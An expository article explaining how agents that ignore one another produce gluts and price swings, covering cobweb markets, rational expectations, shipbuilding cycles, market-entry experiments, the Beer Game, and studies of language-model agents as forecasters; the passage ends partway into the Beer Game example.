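# Agents that ignore one another in a shared environment: how separate sensible decisions produce gluts, price spikes and overload

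## What it means to leave the other agents out of account

A shared environment is anything that several decision-makers both observe and change, such as a market price, a stock of goods, a queue of computing jobs or a codebase. The decision-makers, or agents, may be people, firms, programs or AI models. An agent leaves the others out of account when it chooses its best action by treating their behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. When many agents do this at once, the results can include gluts, price spikes and overloaded machines. Other faults produce the same results, so it can be hard to identify the cause.

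Suppose ten resellers sell the same product, and a market report shows all of them the same 100 units of unmet demand. Each unit costs a reseller 6 dollars, sells for 10, and is worthless if unsold. Each reseller orders 100 units and expects a profit of 400 dollars, so a thousand units arrive. If customers divide evenly among the resellers, each reseller sells 10 units, takes in 100 dollars after spending 600, and loses 500.

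Every reseller was right that customers wanted 100 units. Each wrongly assumed, perhaps without ever stating it, that customers would still want all 100 when its own order arrived. A reseller that took into account the nine others with the same report and the same reason to act on it would have ordered 10 units. If all ten had done so, each would have made 40 dollars.

Competition neglect means judging an opportunity by its present return without allowing for the others who will also take it. Mitchell (1924) described something close to this in *Competitive Illusion as a Cause of Business Cycles*. In his account, manufacturers habitually sold goods before making them. When deliveries lagged, distributors exaggerated or duplicated their orders, and the false demand led to oversupply. *eBay's Crowded Evenings* gives a modern example. A disproportionate share of sellers set their auctions to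 end in the peak bidding hours, when auctions are less likely to end in a sale and prices are lower. The crowding was heavier among sellers who had probably chosen the hour on purpose, so thoughtlessness is a poor explanation.

### Predicting the others

The resellers failed to use part of what psychologists call theory of mind. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it to mean attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas, and in 21 of 24 trials she then picked the photograph that showed the solution.

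The usual test for children concerns false beliefs. A child is told that Sam thinks his ball is in the garage, when it is really in the garden, and is asked where Sam will look. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* describes how a typical five-year-old says the garage, while a typical three-year-old, who knows where the ball is, points to the garden. There is less agreement on what to measure in adults. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, list tests that use stories, animations, film clips and interactive tasks.

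A reseller does not need most of theory of mind. It does not need to model its rivals' feelings, and probably not their beliefs either, as long as it has a decent forecast of how much they will order. The part that matters in a shared environment is an agent's ability to predict how the others' actions will affect it and to act on that prediction.

Game theory has a precise vocabulary for the second half. Write $a_i$ for the action of agent $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else, and $u_i$ for the agent's payoff. An action $a_i^*$ is a best response to $a_{-i}$ if

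$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \geq u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every available } a_i.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's action is a best response to what the others actually do. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines both best response and Nash equilibrium in a slightly more general form that lets agents randomise. In the example, ten orders of 10 units are a Nash equilibrium because, when the others order 90 units in total, an agent can sell a tenth unit but not an eleventh. Ten orders of 100 are not an equilibrium, because each order is a best response to nine rivals who order nothing, when in fact each rival ordered 100.

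Researchers call the steps between ignoring the other agents and reaching equilibrium levels of reasoning. An agent at level 0 forms no belief about the others. An agent at level 1 responds to level 0, an agent at level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as $a^{(k)} = BR(a^{(k-1)})$, where $BR$ is the best response.

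The standard illustration is a guessing game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A naive player guesses 50. One step of reasoning gives 33, two steps give 22, and only infinitely many steps give 0, the Nash equilibrium. People's first guesses average near 37, which Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, interprets as one or two steps. A player can lose by reasoning too far ahead. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, so a player who works out the equilibrium and guesses 0 loses. Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), cited by Teo, found that frontier language models guess around 18. That is also too low against human players, because it assumes they reason further than they do.

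### The error in symbols

Let $s$ be the present state of the shared environment and $s'$ the next one. The true odds of reaching $s'$ depend on everybody's actions: $T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$. An agent that leaves the others out works with a shorter function, which has no place for $a_{-i}$:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$. The formula, which follows the textbook chapter *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* (2024), averages the true outcomes over everything the other agents might do, weighting each outcome by how often they act that way. $P_i$ therefore still includes the other agents' habits, as constants. When those habits change, it seems to the agent that the environment's laws have changed, although $T$ is the same.

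Suppose that for a year the other nine resellers dealt in different goods, and the tenth sold whatever it ordered, up to the level of demand. Its $P_i$ then predicts that if it orders 100 into a gap of 100, it will sell 100, which is a correct summary of that year. Then the report goes out to all ten, the other nine $\pi_j$ switch from "order nothing" to "order 100", and the tenth reseller sells only 10. This is worse than ordinary bad luck, because the same signal prompts all ten to order, so the average is wrong just when the agent relies on it.

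$P_i$ can still be right, however. If the ten resellers had met many such gaps and had always reacted in the same way, each reseller's record would already include the effect of that reaction, and a reseller that had never considered its rivals would still know that it sells 10. Programs that learn by trial and error sometimes do well this way. $P_i$ can be wrong when the signal is new, when the record groups different situations together, or when the others are also learning.

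Merely watching the others doesn't help much either. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods into five classes, from "ignore" at the bottom to "theory of mind" at the top, and put fictitious play in the lowest. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, an agent counts its opponent's past moves and responds to their frequencies as if they were fixed probabilities.

Language-model agents may do something similar. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 GPT-5 agents decide, over six rounds, whether to join a public project. An agent that joined received its private value, plus a bonus $\beta$ for every participant, minus a publicly announced cost. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current cost, so the order of the costs should not matter.

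When costs rose steadily and $\beta$ was low (0.25), three rounds of history cut the typical distance from equilibrium from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When costs jumped between high and low, six rounds of history left it at 6.5, about the same as for agents with no history in a separate baseline. With $\beta$ at 0.75, the figure for jumping costs was 13.9. The paper concludes that the agents were extending a trend more than reasoning about one another. That seems broadly right, but one sequence, labelled "diverging", fits less well, since three rounds of history brought the distance down to 3.3 at the low $\beta$ and 8.8 at the high one. The game also differs from the resellers' because agents benefit when others join, so a bad forecast leads to a project with the wrong number of participants rather than a glut.

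### What "rational on its own information" claims

Saying that each reseller acted rationally on its own information means only that its action was a best response to what it believed, whether or not that belief was true or well grounded. If a reseller knows that nine competitors subscribe to the same report and orders 100 units anyway, its plan is consistent with a belief it formed carelessly.

Zhang and Sarkar measured the two things separately in four language models. They built games in which nearly every level of reasoning has its own correct move, told the models how deeply the opponent reasons, and compared the models' moves with their written reasoning. In one of the games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose exactly the right move in 49% of trials and came within one level of it in 99%. Almost every step in its reasoning was a correct best response. When it missed, it had taken the wrong number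 of steps, so its move suited an opponent who reasoned slightly more or less deeply than the one it faced.

### Four causes and a test

At least four faults can lead to a bad joint outcome. The simplest is having no model of the other agents, as with the ten orders of 100.

An agent can also have a wrong model of the others. In a variant of the example, customers go to resellers in proportion to the stock on their shelves instead of spreading evenly. Each reseller now expects its nine rivals to order 100 units each. With 900 units already on the way, even a single extra unit would bring in about 1.11 dollars on average and cost 6, so the reseller orders nothing. All ten reason this way, so nothing arrives and 100 units of demand go unserved. A reseller that reasons one step further foresees the empty shelves and orders 100. Level 2 therefore behaves like level 0, and an observer who sees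 only the order cannot tell an agent that ignored its rivals from one that tried to out-think them. Zhang and Sarkar found the same flaw in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to measure depth of reasoning.

Agents can also predict one another correctly and still do badly, because their interests conflict. Under the same rule that stock attracts customers, if nine resellers order 10 units each, the tenth can raise its profit from 40 dollars to about 70 by ordering 32, since the larger stock draws buyers away from the rest. Every reseller has this incentive. If the total ordered, $A$, is at least 100, a reseller that orders $a_i$ units earns $1000\,a_i/A - 6a_i$ dollars, and none can gain by changing its own order when each orders 15. Together they then order 150 units for 100 units of demand, and each earns 10 dollars instead of the 40 it would earn if all ordered 10, even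 though each predicted the others' orders correctly. *A game of competitive investment* uses a model of this type, in which firms share a total return in proportion to what they invest, to explain why industries keep building too much capacity. The extreme case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off if neither betrayed the other, but each does better by betraying whatever the other does, so even a perfect forecast of the other's choice would not change their decisions.

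Finally, an agent can misjudge how long its own actions take to have an effect. Suppose a reseller orders the 10 units it needs and delivery takes three weeks. After one week the shelf is still empty, so it orders 10 more, and a week later another 10. If all ten resellers do this, 300 units arrive. Each has forgotten its supply line, the goods it has ordered but not yet received. This mistake doesn't require misjudging rivals, since a reseller with no competitors could also make it.

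Most of these can be told apart by correcting the agents' beliefs, leaving their goals unchanged, and seeing whether the outcome improves. If customers spread evenly, true beliefs about the other agents reduce the total from 1,000 units to 100, which removes the surplus. If stock attracts customers, true beliefs reduce the total only to 150, so 850 of the 900 surplus units came from leaving the others out of account and 50 from conflicting interests. Real cases seldom divide so cleanly. Where delay is the cause, the agent needs a correct belief about its own outstanding orders, and information about rivals would not change the 300 units. The outcome is little help in telling whether agents had no model of the others or a wrong one. To find out, somebody has to ask the agents, before they act, what they expect the others to do.

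Zhang and Sarkar ran something close to this test. They either told the models the opponent's level or had them infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, with the same payoffs in both conditions. In an auction game, three of the four models chose the right move in about 90% of trials when told the level. When they had to infer it, all four were right in only 10 to 18% of trials, mostly missing by one level. In a bargaining game, accuracy was 49 to 88% when the models were told and under 3% when they had to infer. In a third game, having to infer the level did no appreciable harm, and Sonnet 4.6 even improved. So in the auction and bargaining games, much of the failure was in working out the opponent's level.

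When the opponent reasoned at the deepest level tested, the models identified it almost perfectly from its moves, yet in 64 of 80 trials they made the move of a player who does not reason about the opponent at all. An agent can therefore fail to use a corrected belief, and anyone relying on the test would then wrongly conclude that beliefs were never the problem.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a stark gap between knowing and doing in older open models. The models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the next move correctly 97% of the time but still played about as well as chance, scoring 0.97 points a round less than perfect play. Acting on its own predictions would have cut that shortfall to 0.05. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this gap among the main criticisms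 of how researchers test theory of mind in language models. The gap looks smaller in the newer models, whose stated beliefs and moves agreed closely when Zhang and Sarkar told them the opponent's level.

The result of the test also depends on how many agents receive the correction. In the version where customers spread evenly, correcting only one of the ten resellers reduces the total from 1,000 units to 910, so the correction seems to have failed even though the diagnosis was right. In the version where stock attracts customers, if all ten are told what the others ordered last time, they all order nothing, and this is even more certain if they reason alike. The test therefore has to give the agents a belief that remains true after they have all acted on it.

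## Farmers and shipowners who respond to today's price

A pig farmer has to decide how many animals to breed months before knowing what they will sell for. The easiest forecast is the current price. If pork is expensive this year, every farmer who forecasts this way breeds more pigs, all the pigs reach the market in the same season, and the price falls. The same farmers then forecast a low price and breed too few pigs for the season after.

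Economists call this the cobweb model, because on a graph the successive prices trace a web around the point where supply meets demand. Mordecai Ezekiel, an American agricultural economist, gave the standard account in 1938. According to *Cobweb theory market stability and price expectations*, he traced the idea to Ricci in Italy, Tinbergen in the Netherlands and Schultz in the United States, who apparently worked it out independently in 1930. Unlike the ten resellers, who saw one report about one gap in demand, farmers meet much the same situation every season and can learn from it, so the debate about the cobweb has largely been about whether they do.

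### Two markets with the same equilibrium

Suppose that the price depends on the quantity brought to market, and that farmers choose the quantity by looking at the previous price:

$$P_t = 100 - Q_t, \qquad Q_t = 10 + 0.8\,P_{t-1}$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $P_t = 90 - 0.8\,P_{t-1}$. At a price of 50, farmers produce 50 units, and the price stays at 50. If a drought pushes the price up to 70, farmers produce 66 units for the next season, and the price drops to 34. At 34 they produce only 37.2 units, so the price climbs to 62.8, then falls to 39.76. Each price is on the opposite side of 50 from the one before and 80% as far away, so the swings die out.

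In another market farmers respond more strongly, with $Q_t = 1.25\,P_{t-1} - 12.5$. The equilibrium is still 50, but each miss is 25% larger than the last.

| Season | Price in the damped market | Price in the explosive market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 34 | 25 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 81.25 |
| 3 | 39.76 | 10.94 |
| 4 | 58.19 | 98.83 |

After the price of 98.83, farmers in the explosive market produce 111 units, more than buyers would take even for free, and the price falls to zero. Nobody produces for the following season, so the price jumps to 100, and the market alternates between 100 and zero forever. Ezekiel concluded that competition does not automatically correct such swings, even if demand and costs never change.

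The test from the resellers' example works here too. If every farmer expects a price of 50, every farmer's output is a best response, and the swings disappear in both markets even though pigs take just as long to grow. The delay forces farmers to forecast, but it does no harm once the forecast is right. The farmers' conflicting interests cost them money and benefit their customers, but don't cause swings. A cartel of all the farmers in the damped market would produce about 34.6 units and sell them at 65.4, whereas competing farmers with perfect foresight produce 50 and sell them at 50.

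The similarity of the farmers' forecasts matters as much as the fact that they ignore one another. If half of them expected a price of 70 and the other half expected 30, together they would produce 50 units and the price would be 50, even though every forecast was wrong.

### Muth's objection

The cobweb arises only if farmers make the same mistake every season. Schultz had recognised that his theory implied they did not learn from experience, and wrote that such behaviour was not "extremely improbable". Muth (1961) found this hard to accept. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, he argued that economists assumed producers were rational in everything except their forecasts, and proposed that producers' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Farmers in the cobweb market would then expect the equilibrium price, and only unforeseeable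 events such as the weather would move the actual price away from it.

His main argument was that if the theory predicted prices much better than the farmers did, somebody who knew it could make money by storing the goods, running a farm or selling forecasts. For example, just after the price of 70 in the damped market, a farmer with one per cent of that market would normally expect 70 again, as everyone else does, and raise 0.66 units. The last part of that output would cost 70 dollars per unit to raise but sell at 34. A farmer who foresaw the price of 34 would raise 0.372 units and end up about 5.18 dollars better off.

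But the forecast of 34 is valuable only while few people have it. If every farmer gets it, they all cut back, and the price ends up at 62.8. Only a forecast of 50 stays true after everyone has acted on it. Muth's hypothesis includes the claim that a public prediction should have no substantial effect on the market, unless it rests on inside information, because producers already expect roughly what the theory predicts.

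Muth did not claim that individual farmers forecast well. Their errors have a negligible effect on the total as long as they are not strongly correlated, and the errors of the farmers who expect 70 and 30 are not. So the cobweb requires a shared error that persists, and Muth thought profit-seeking would remove it.

Muth also cited evidence against the cobweb model. In a cobweb, a high forecast leads to a low price, so forecasts and outcomes should move in opposite directions. Surveys of firms found that they moved in the same direction, although firms underestimated the size of the changes. One study found that farmers' average forecast was considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation. Actual cycles were also too long for a pure cobweb, which goes from one peak to the next in two production periods. Coase and Fowler had noticed in 1935 that the pig cycle lasted longer than that. If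 the cattle price cycle in the chart Ezekiel used as evidence were a pure cobweb, cattle would take five to seven years to produce. Muth added that random shocks alone can produce surprisingly regular cycles.

This evidence is strong against the idea that farmers expect the last price to continue, but weaker against the broader idea that they fail to allow for one another. Farmers who built up their herds gradually over several good years, each without thinking of the others, would also produce a long cycle. Muth himself advised caution in comparing cycle lengths, because shocks that last more than one season lengthen the cycles.

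*Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) called the literature "strangely vague" about how producers would come to have rational expectations. Muth had relied on competition to eliminate bad forecasters, but how well that works depends on how much a good forecast costs and how hard it is to make. A farmer may have to know the slopes of supply and demand, and also has to believe that the other farmers know them.

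### Thinking one step further

Farmers might try to avoid the cobweb by thinking harder about what the others will do. Each further level of reasoning would move the market one row down the table of prices.

At level 0, farmers expect the price of 70 to continue. In the damped market they produce 66 units, and the price is 34. A level-1 farmer foresees this and plans for 34. If every farmer is at level 1, however, they produce 37.2 units and the price is 62.8. Farmers at level 2 foresee the 62.8, and their reaction brings the price to 39.76. When everyone reasons at level $k$, the price is

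$$P^{(k)} = 50 + 20\,(-c)^{k+1},$$

where $c$ is 0.8 in the damped market and 1.25 in the explosive one. These are the same numbers that the farmers would have produced over several seasons by looking only at the last price. They now work through them in their heads before a single pig is born.

In the damped market, each extra step of reasoning brings the price closer to the equilibrium of 50 dollars, but slowly. Going from level 0 to level 2 reduces the gap from 16 dollars to about 10, and getting within a dollar takes level 13. People typically manage one or two steps in guessing games, so better reasoning would help these farmers only a little. In the explosive market, extra steps widen the gap, from 25 dollars at level 0 to 31 at level 1 and 39 at level 2.

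In 1992, the French economist Roger Guesnerie asked whether farmers could reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, without assuming a starting price such as 70, if they all knew how the market worked and knew that the others were rational. He called an equilibrium that they could reach this way eductively stable. In the damped market, everybody knows that the price must be between 0 and 100. Farmers will then produce between 10 and 90 units, so the price must be between 10 and 90. Since everybody can work this out, output and price must both be between 18 and 82. The next round of reasoning narrows the range to between 24.4 and 75.6, and it keeps shrinking towards 50.

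In the explosive market, this reasoning cannot narrow the range of possible prices. If the price could be anything from 0 to 100, farmers might produce anything from nothing to 112.5 units, so the price could still be anything from 0 to 100. Every farmer may know that 50 is the equilibrium price and still have no reason to expect it. If a farmer suspects that the others' forecasts will be a dollar too high on average, the best forecast is 1.25 dollars too low, so small doubts grow as farmers reason about one another's forecasts. In the damped market, the best forecast is only 80 cents too low, so the doubts shrink. Guesnerie's condition is that supply responds less strongly to price than demand does, which is also the condition for Ezekiel's swings to die out.

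In both markets, a single farmer among many profits by thinking one step further than the rest. In the explosive market, a correction that prompts this step makes things worse if every farmer receives it, but can work almost perfectly if fewer than half do. If 44% of the farmers there plan for a price of 25 and the other 56% still expect 70, the average forecast and the resulting price are both about 50.

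### What people do in laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments can test whether people learn to avoid cobweb price swings. In *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003) asked participants to predict the next price in a market where the price depended on their own predictions. The participants didn't know the market's equations and saw only past prices and their own past forecasts. The experiment used stable, unstable and strongly unstable versions of the market. In the stable version, prices stayed close to the equilibrium, as Muth would have expected. In the other two, they averaged near the equilibrium but swung around it much more than his theory predicts.

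A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, put 78 participants into 13 markets of six people each. Some markets worked like a cobweb, and the others worked like a market for shares or houses, where people buy when they expect a rise and so push the price up. In the published version of the experiment, the prices followed these two rules, where $\bar p^e_t$ is the average of the six forecasts and $\epsilon_t$ is a small random disturbance:

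$$\text{cobweb: } p_t = \tfrac{20}{21}(123 - \bar p^e_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \text{asset: } p_t = \tfrac{20}{21}(\bar p^e_t + 3) + \epsilon_t$$

Both markets had an equilibrium price of 60, and their prices responded equally strongly to the average forecast but in opposite directions. Each participant made 50 forecasts and earned up to 1,300 points for each, with fewer points for larger errors and none for errors of 7 or more. Nobody could gain from another participant's loss, so conflicting interests cannot explain the results.

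In the cobweb markets, people usually reached the equilibrium within ten rounds. This is much faster than the simple cobweb model predicts, in which everyone expects the last price to repeat. Under that model, a gap of 20 from the equilibrium would have shrunk by less than 5% a round, leaving about 12 after ten rounds, and would have taken 62 rounds to fall below 1. The asset markets were far less orderly. Some settled by the end, while others kept fluctuating or stayed slightly above 60.

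The payoffs help explain the difference. Suppose all six people forecast 70. In the cobweb market the price is then near 50.5, and nobody earns anything. In the asset market it is near 69.5, and everyone earns about 1,294 of a possible 1,300 points. A mistaken forecast that everyone shares in the asset market brings the price close to it, so participants have little reason to notice the mistake.

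People in the cobweb market did not need to reason about one another to do well. A forecaster who averages the last price and their own last forecast ignores the other participants. If all six do this after forecasting 80, the price falls to about 41, their next forecast is about 60.5, and the market has nearly settled in one step. The same rule also stabilizes the explosive market in the earlier example, where the price goes from 25 in the first bad season to 53.1 and then to 49.6. Cautious learning from experience can remove swings that a level-1 farmer's reasoning would make larger.

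This works partly because everyone averages in the same way. In *The Instability of a Heterogeneous Cobweb economy*, Sonnemans, Hommes and colleagues (1999) studied markets in which participants' forecasting strategies competed. By the final round, 60% of the price fluctuations appeared chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern. When the researchers simulated markets in which everyone used the same strategy, prices usually either converged or repeated a regular cycle. Muth's claim that individual errors cancel out therefore holds for errors scattered at random around the right forecast, but does not cover forecasting rules that keep reacting to prices caused by other rules.

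### Language models as forecasters

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the cobweb and asset market experiments with six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents in place of people, using versions available in spring 2024. They told the agents which kind of market they were in and how it worked. In the cobweb market, GPT-4 reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 rounds, only slightly later than people. GPT-3.5 took about 25, and its swings sometimes grew before they shrank.

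GPT-4 managed this only when it could see its own reasoning from at least three earlier rounds. With one round of reasoning it never settled, although it still had the full record of prices and forecasts, so a lack of price data can't have been the problem. Without its earlier reasoning, the agent may have kept starting again from the last price.

The researchers also estimated each agent's forecasting rule. In the cobweb market, the language-model agents appeared naive, meaning they expected the last price to continue. This seems inconsistent with GPT-4's results, since prices would have taken far more than 15 rounds to settle if the agents were purely naive. The mismatch probably arises because the estimates leave out the opening rounds, when most of the learning takes place. Once prices have settled near 60, an agent that repeats the last price and one that has worked out the equilibrium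 make almost the same forecast.

Newer models are better at finding the equilibrium when they share a market only with copies of themselves, but this can change when other models take part. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different asset market, again with six agents, 50 rounds and an equilibrium of 60. The agents knew the interest rate and the average dividend, from which they could have calculated the equilibrium, but not the price equation or the number of other participants. When all six agents were copies of one model, three of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. Five others produced bubbles, in which the price rose to several times its equilibrium value and then crashed. The remaining seven did neither, and most of their forecasts were biased.

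The researchers then mixed six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six had produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies, yet about half of the mixed runs had a bubble. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 quiet rounds. The steadier models must have raised their forecasts too, since the price could not have risen as high if they had kept forecasting 60.

To see how, the researchers placed one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that always produces bubbles. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, saw that they could earn more, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, mixing the trend with the equilibrium price. Gemini soon showed theory of mind, in the sense used here, without being asked to. It wrote about how the other participants were forecasting, predicted their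 next forecasts and based its own on them.

| Sixth agent, alongside five Qwen3-14B | Its earnings per round | Earnings of each Qwen agent | Rounds from start of bubble to peak | Rounds from peak to half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini earned more than its rivals, and the bubbles in its markets rose and collapsed faster. GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents around it but slowed the bubbles down, partly because a single low forecast lowers the price. If five agents forecast 600 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 489. If the sixth predicts the others correctly and also forecasts 600, the price is about 574. An agent that models its neighbours in an asset market has good reason to match their forecasts, and the price then loses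 the restraint of a differing forecast.

In a cobweb market, a farmer who models the other farmers and foresees a glut breeds fewer pigs, which makes the glut a little smaller. So whether an agent with good theory of mind calms a market or disturbs it depends on whether its best response is to do the opposite of the crowd or the same.

Gemini may also have owed part of its advantage to prior knowledge of the market. It sometimes referred to the price equation, which the instructions never mentioned, and when asked directly it recognised the original experiment from 2008. The Qwen agents showed no sign of knowing it. Because Gemini both modelled its rivals and knew more about the market than they did, the results don't show how much each contributed to its earnings.

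### Shipowners

Farmers can learn from a new price every season, but owners of dry bulk ships, which carry coal, ore and grain, order vessels that arrive long after the decision and stay in service for decades. When trade grows quickly, the existing fleet earns high charter rates, so many owners order ships that then arrive together.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, compared ship earnings, second-hand ship prices, orders for new vessels and owners' later returns. When earnings were high, so were ship prices and investment, but later returns were low, which meant that owners who bought in good times paid too much. Greenwood and Hanson explained this with a model in which owners expect a surge in demand to last longer than it will and allow for only some of the new ships that rivals will order in response.

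A simplified version of the problem shows how the two mistakes work. Suppose that after a surge in trade, charter rates would be 18,000 dollars a day above normal if nobody ordered new ships. Owners order more ships the higher they expect rates to be, and for every dollar of extra rate they expect, the resulting ships take 80 cents off the actual rate. Let $D$ be the true 18,000, $\hat D$ what owners believe it to be, and $\theta$ the share of their rivals' response that they foresee. The extra rate they expect, $e$, and the one they get, $r$, are then

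$$e = \hat D - 0.8\,\theta e, \qquad r = D - 0.8\,e.$$

Owners with accurate beliefs ($\theta = 1$) expect an extra 10,000 dollars a day and get it. Owners who foresee half of their rivals' response expect about 12,900 and get 7,700. Owners who ignore their rivals completely expect 18,000 and get 3,600, which is the same cobweb pattern as in pig farming.

Owners who foresee their rivals' orders perfectly but exaggerate demand, believing that $\hat D$ is 32,400, also expect 18,000 and get 3,600. They order the same number of ships as the owners who forgot about their rivals, so we can't tell from a single boom which mistake owners made. Greenwood and Hanson put both mistakes into one model, estimated it from the history of the industry, and found that fairly modest errors in expectations were enough to cause dramatic excess swings in prices and investment. The finding that good times precede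 poor returns comes from the data, while the estimate of how much each mistake contributed depends much more on the model. Asking owners during a boom how large they expected the world fleet to become would be a more direct test, because competition neglect is an error about that number.

A glut of ships can also develop when owners take their competitors into account, because ships take so long to build that demand may collapse before they arrive. Container lines ordered heavily in the mid-2000s, when world trade was booming, and received many of the ships after the financial crisis of 2008. An owner who allowed for every rival's orders in 2006 would still have been surprised by the crisis. Jeon (2017) studies this episode as a problem of forecasting demand, and many people in the industry also see it that way.

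Delays can also make investment more stable. In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, Kalouptsidi (2014) modelled the bulk fleet with ships taking longer to build when many owners are ordering, and used second-hand sales to estimate what owners thought a ship was worth. In that model, removing the delays lowers ship prices and makes investment both higher and more volatile. Full shipyards seem to limit investment during a boom, but they also make each owner's mistake last longer, since nobody sees the result of an order until years later.

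Owners who earn low returns after a boom could also be acting rationally if they demand less compensation for risk when business is good. They would willingly pay high prices for a small return, without making a mistake. This explanation is less plausible if the returns predictable during the boom were below those on safe government debt. Ships lose value in recessions, when most investors can least afford a loss, so it is hard to see why anybody would knowingly accept a lower return on a ship than on a safe bond.

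### Entering a market

Ordering a ship is like opening a restaurant or launching a product, in that it pays well only if few others do the same. In experiments, separate decisions of this kind sometimes produce a good collective result. In one that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in 1988, participants chose simultaneously and without talking whether to enter a market whose capacity they knew, and each additional entrant reduced the payoff for all. The number who entered came close to the equilibrium, which Kahneman wrote "looks like magic" to a psychologist.

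The forecasting experiments make it less surprising that the number of entrants can settle near capacity even if no individual has a good theory of what the others will do. Entrants who lose money can stay out next time, and people who stayed out can see that they missed a profit. In games where people repeatedly decide whether to go to a crowded place, however, the total doesn't always settle near capacity.

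In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo ran a version of the game in which entrants also differed in skill. The market had room for a set number of successful entrants, who shared 50 dollars according to their rank. Every entrant beyond that number lost 10 dollars, so if five too many entered, the entrants as a group earned nothing. Chance determined the ranks in some rounds, and scores on puzzles or trivia questions determined them in others. More people entered when skill mattered. The excess was largest among participants who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings, and in those sessions the entrants as a group lost money.

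Participants also had to forecast how many people would enter, which helps distinguish people who don't consider the others from people who misjudge them. Their forecasts were fairly accurate. Many expected the average entrant to lose money but entered anyway, because they thought they would do better than average. They misjudged how good their rivals were. In particular, they overlooked that everybody else in the room had also volunteered because they thought they were good at puzzles. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. Telling such people how many others will enter would not change their decision, since they already know.

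Uri Simonsohn's study of eBay auctions found that sellers crowded into the busiest bidding hours. This is closer to competition neglect in the strict sense, because skill plays little part in choosing when an auction ends. Sellers also learn slowly from experience, because they see what an item fetched on one evening but not what it would have fetched at a quieter hour. Kahneman's players, by contrast, could compare entering with staying out after every round. A shipowner has even less to learn from than an eBay seller, because a career may include only a few complete booms, each with a different cause.

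## The Beer Game with human players

The Beer Game is a role-playing exercise from MIT that teaches management students how a supply chain behaves. Unlike farmers or shipowners, who all sell into one market, the firms in a supply chain sell to one another in sequence, and each sees little more than the orders of the firm it supplies.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week a player receives beer, fills the incoming order, and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory brews its own beer, which takes three weeks. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer but not yet delivered (the backlog) costs a dollar a week. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and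 the players may not talk to one another. All four try to minimise the team's total cost, so conflicting interests should play no part.

Most teams produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer. The effect also occurs in real supply chains. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that Procter & Gamble found distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. The bullwhip ratio, which measures the effect, is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of either customer demand or the orders the firm receives.

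### One increase in demand

Suppose every firm has 12 cases in stock and sells 4 a week. From week 5 on, the public buys 8 cases a week. Each player orders what its customer has just ordered, plus enough cases to bring its stock back to 12. The table shows the retailer and the wholesaler, assuming the distributor never runs out. Negative stock is backlog.

| Week | Retailer's stock | Retailer's order | Wholesaler's stock | Wholesaler's order |
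|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | −4 | 24 | −8 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | −44 | 80 |
| 12 | −8 | 28 | −28 | 60 |
| 14 | 32 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| 17 | 104 | 0 | 208 | 0 |

In week 5 the retailer receives 4 cases, sells 8 and has 8 left, so it orders 8 plus the missing 4. This order can't arrive before week 9. Meanwhile its stock keeps falling, and every week the retailer orders the missing cases again. These inflated orders leave the wholesaler short in week 8, and the wholesaler then makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Its shortage also delays the retailer's beer, so the retailer orders even more.

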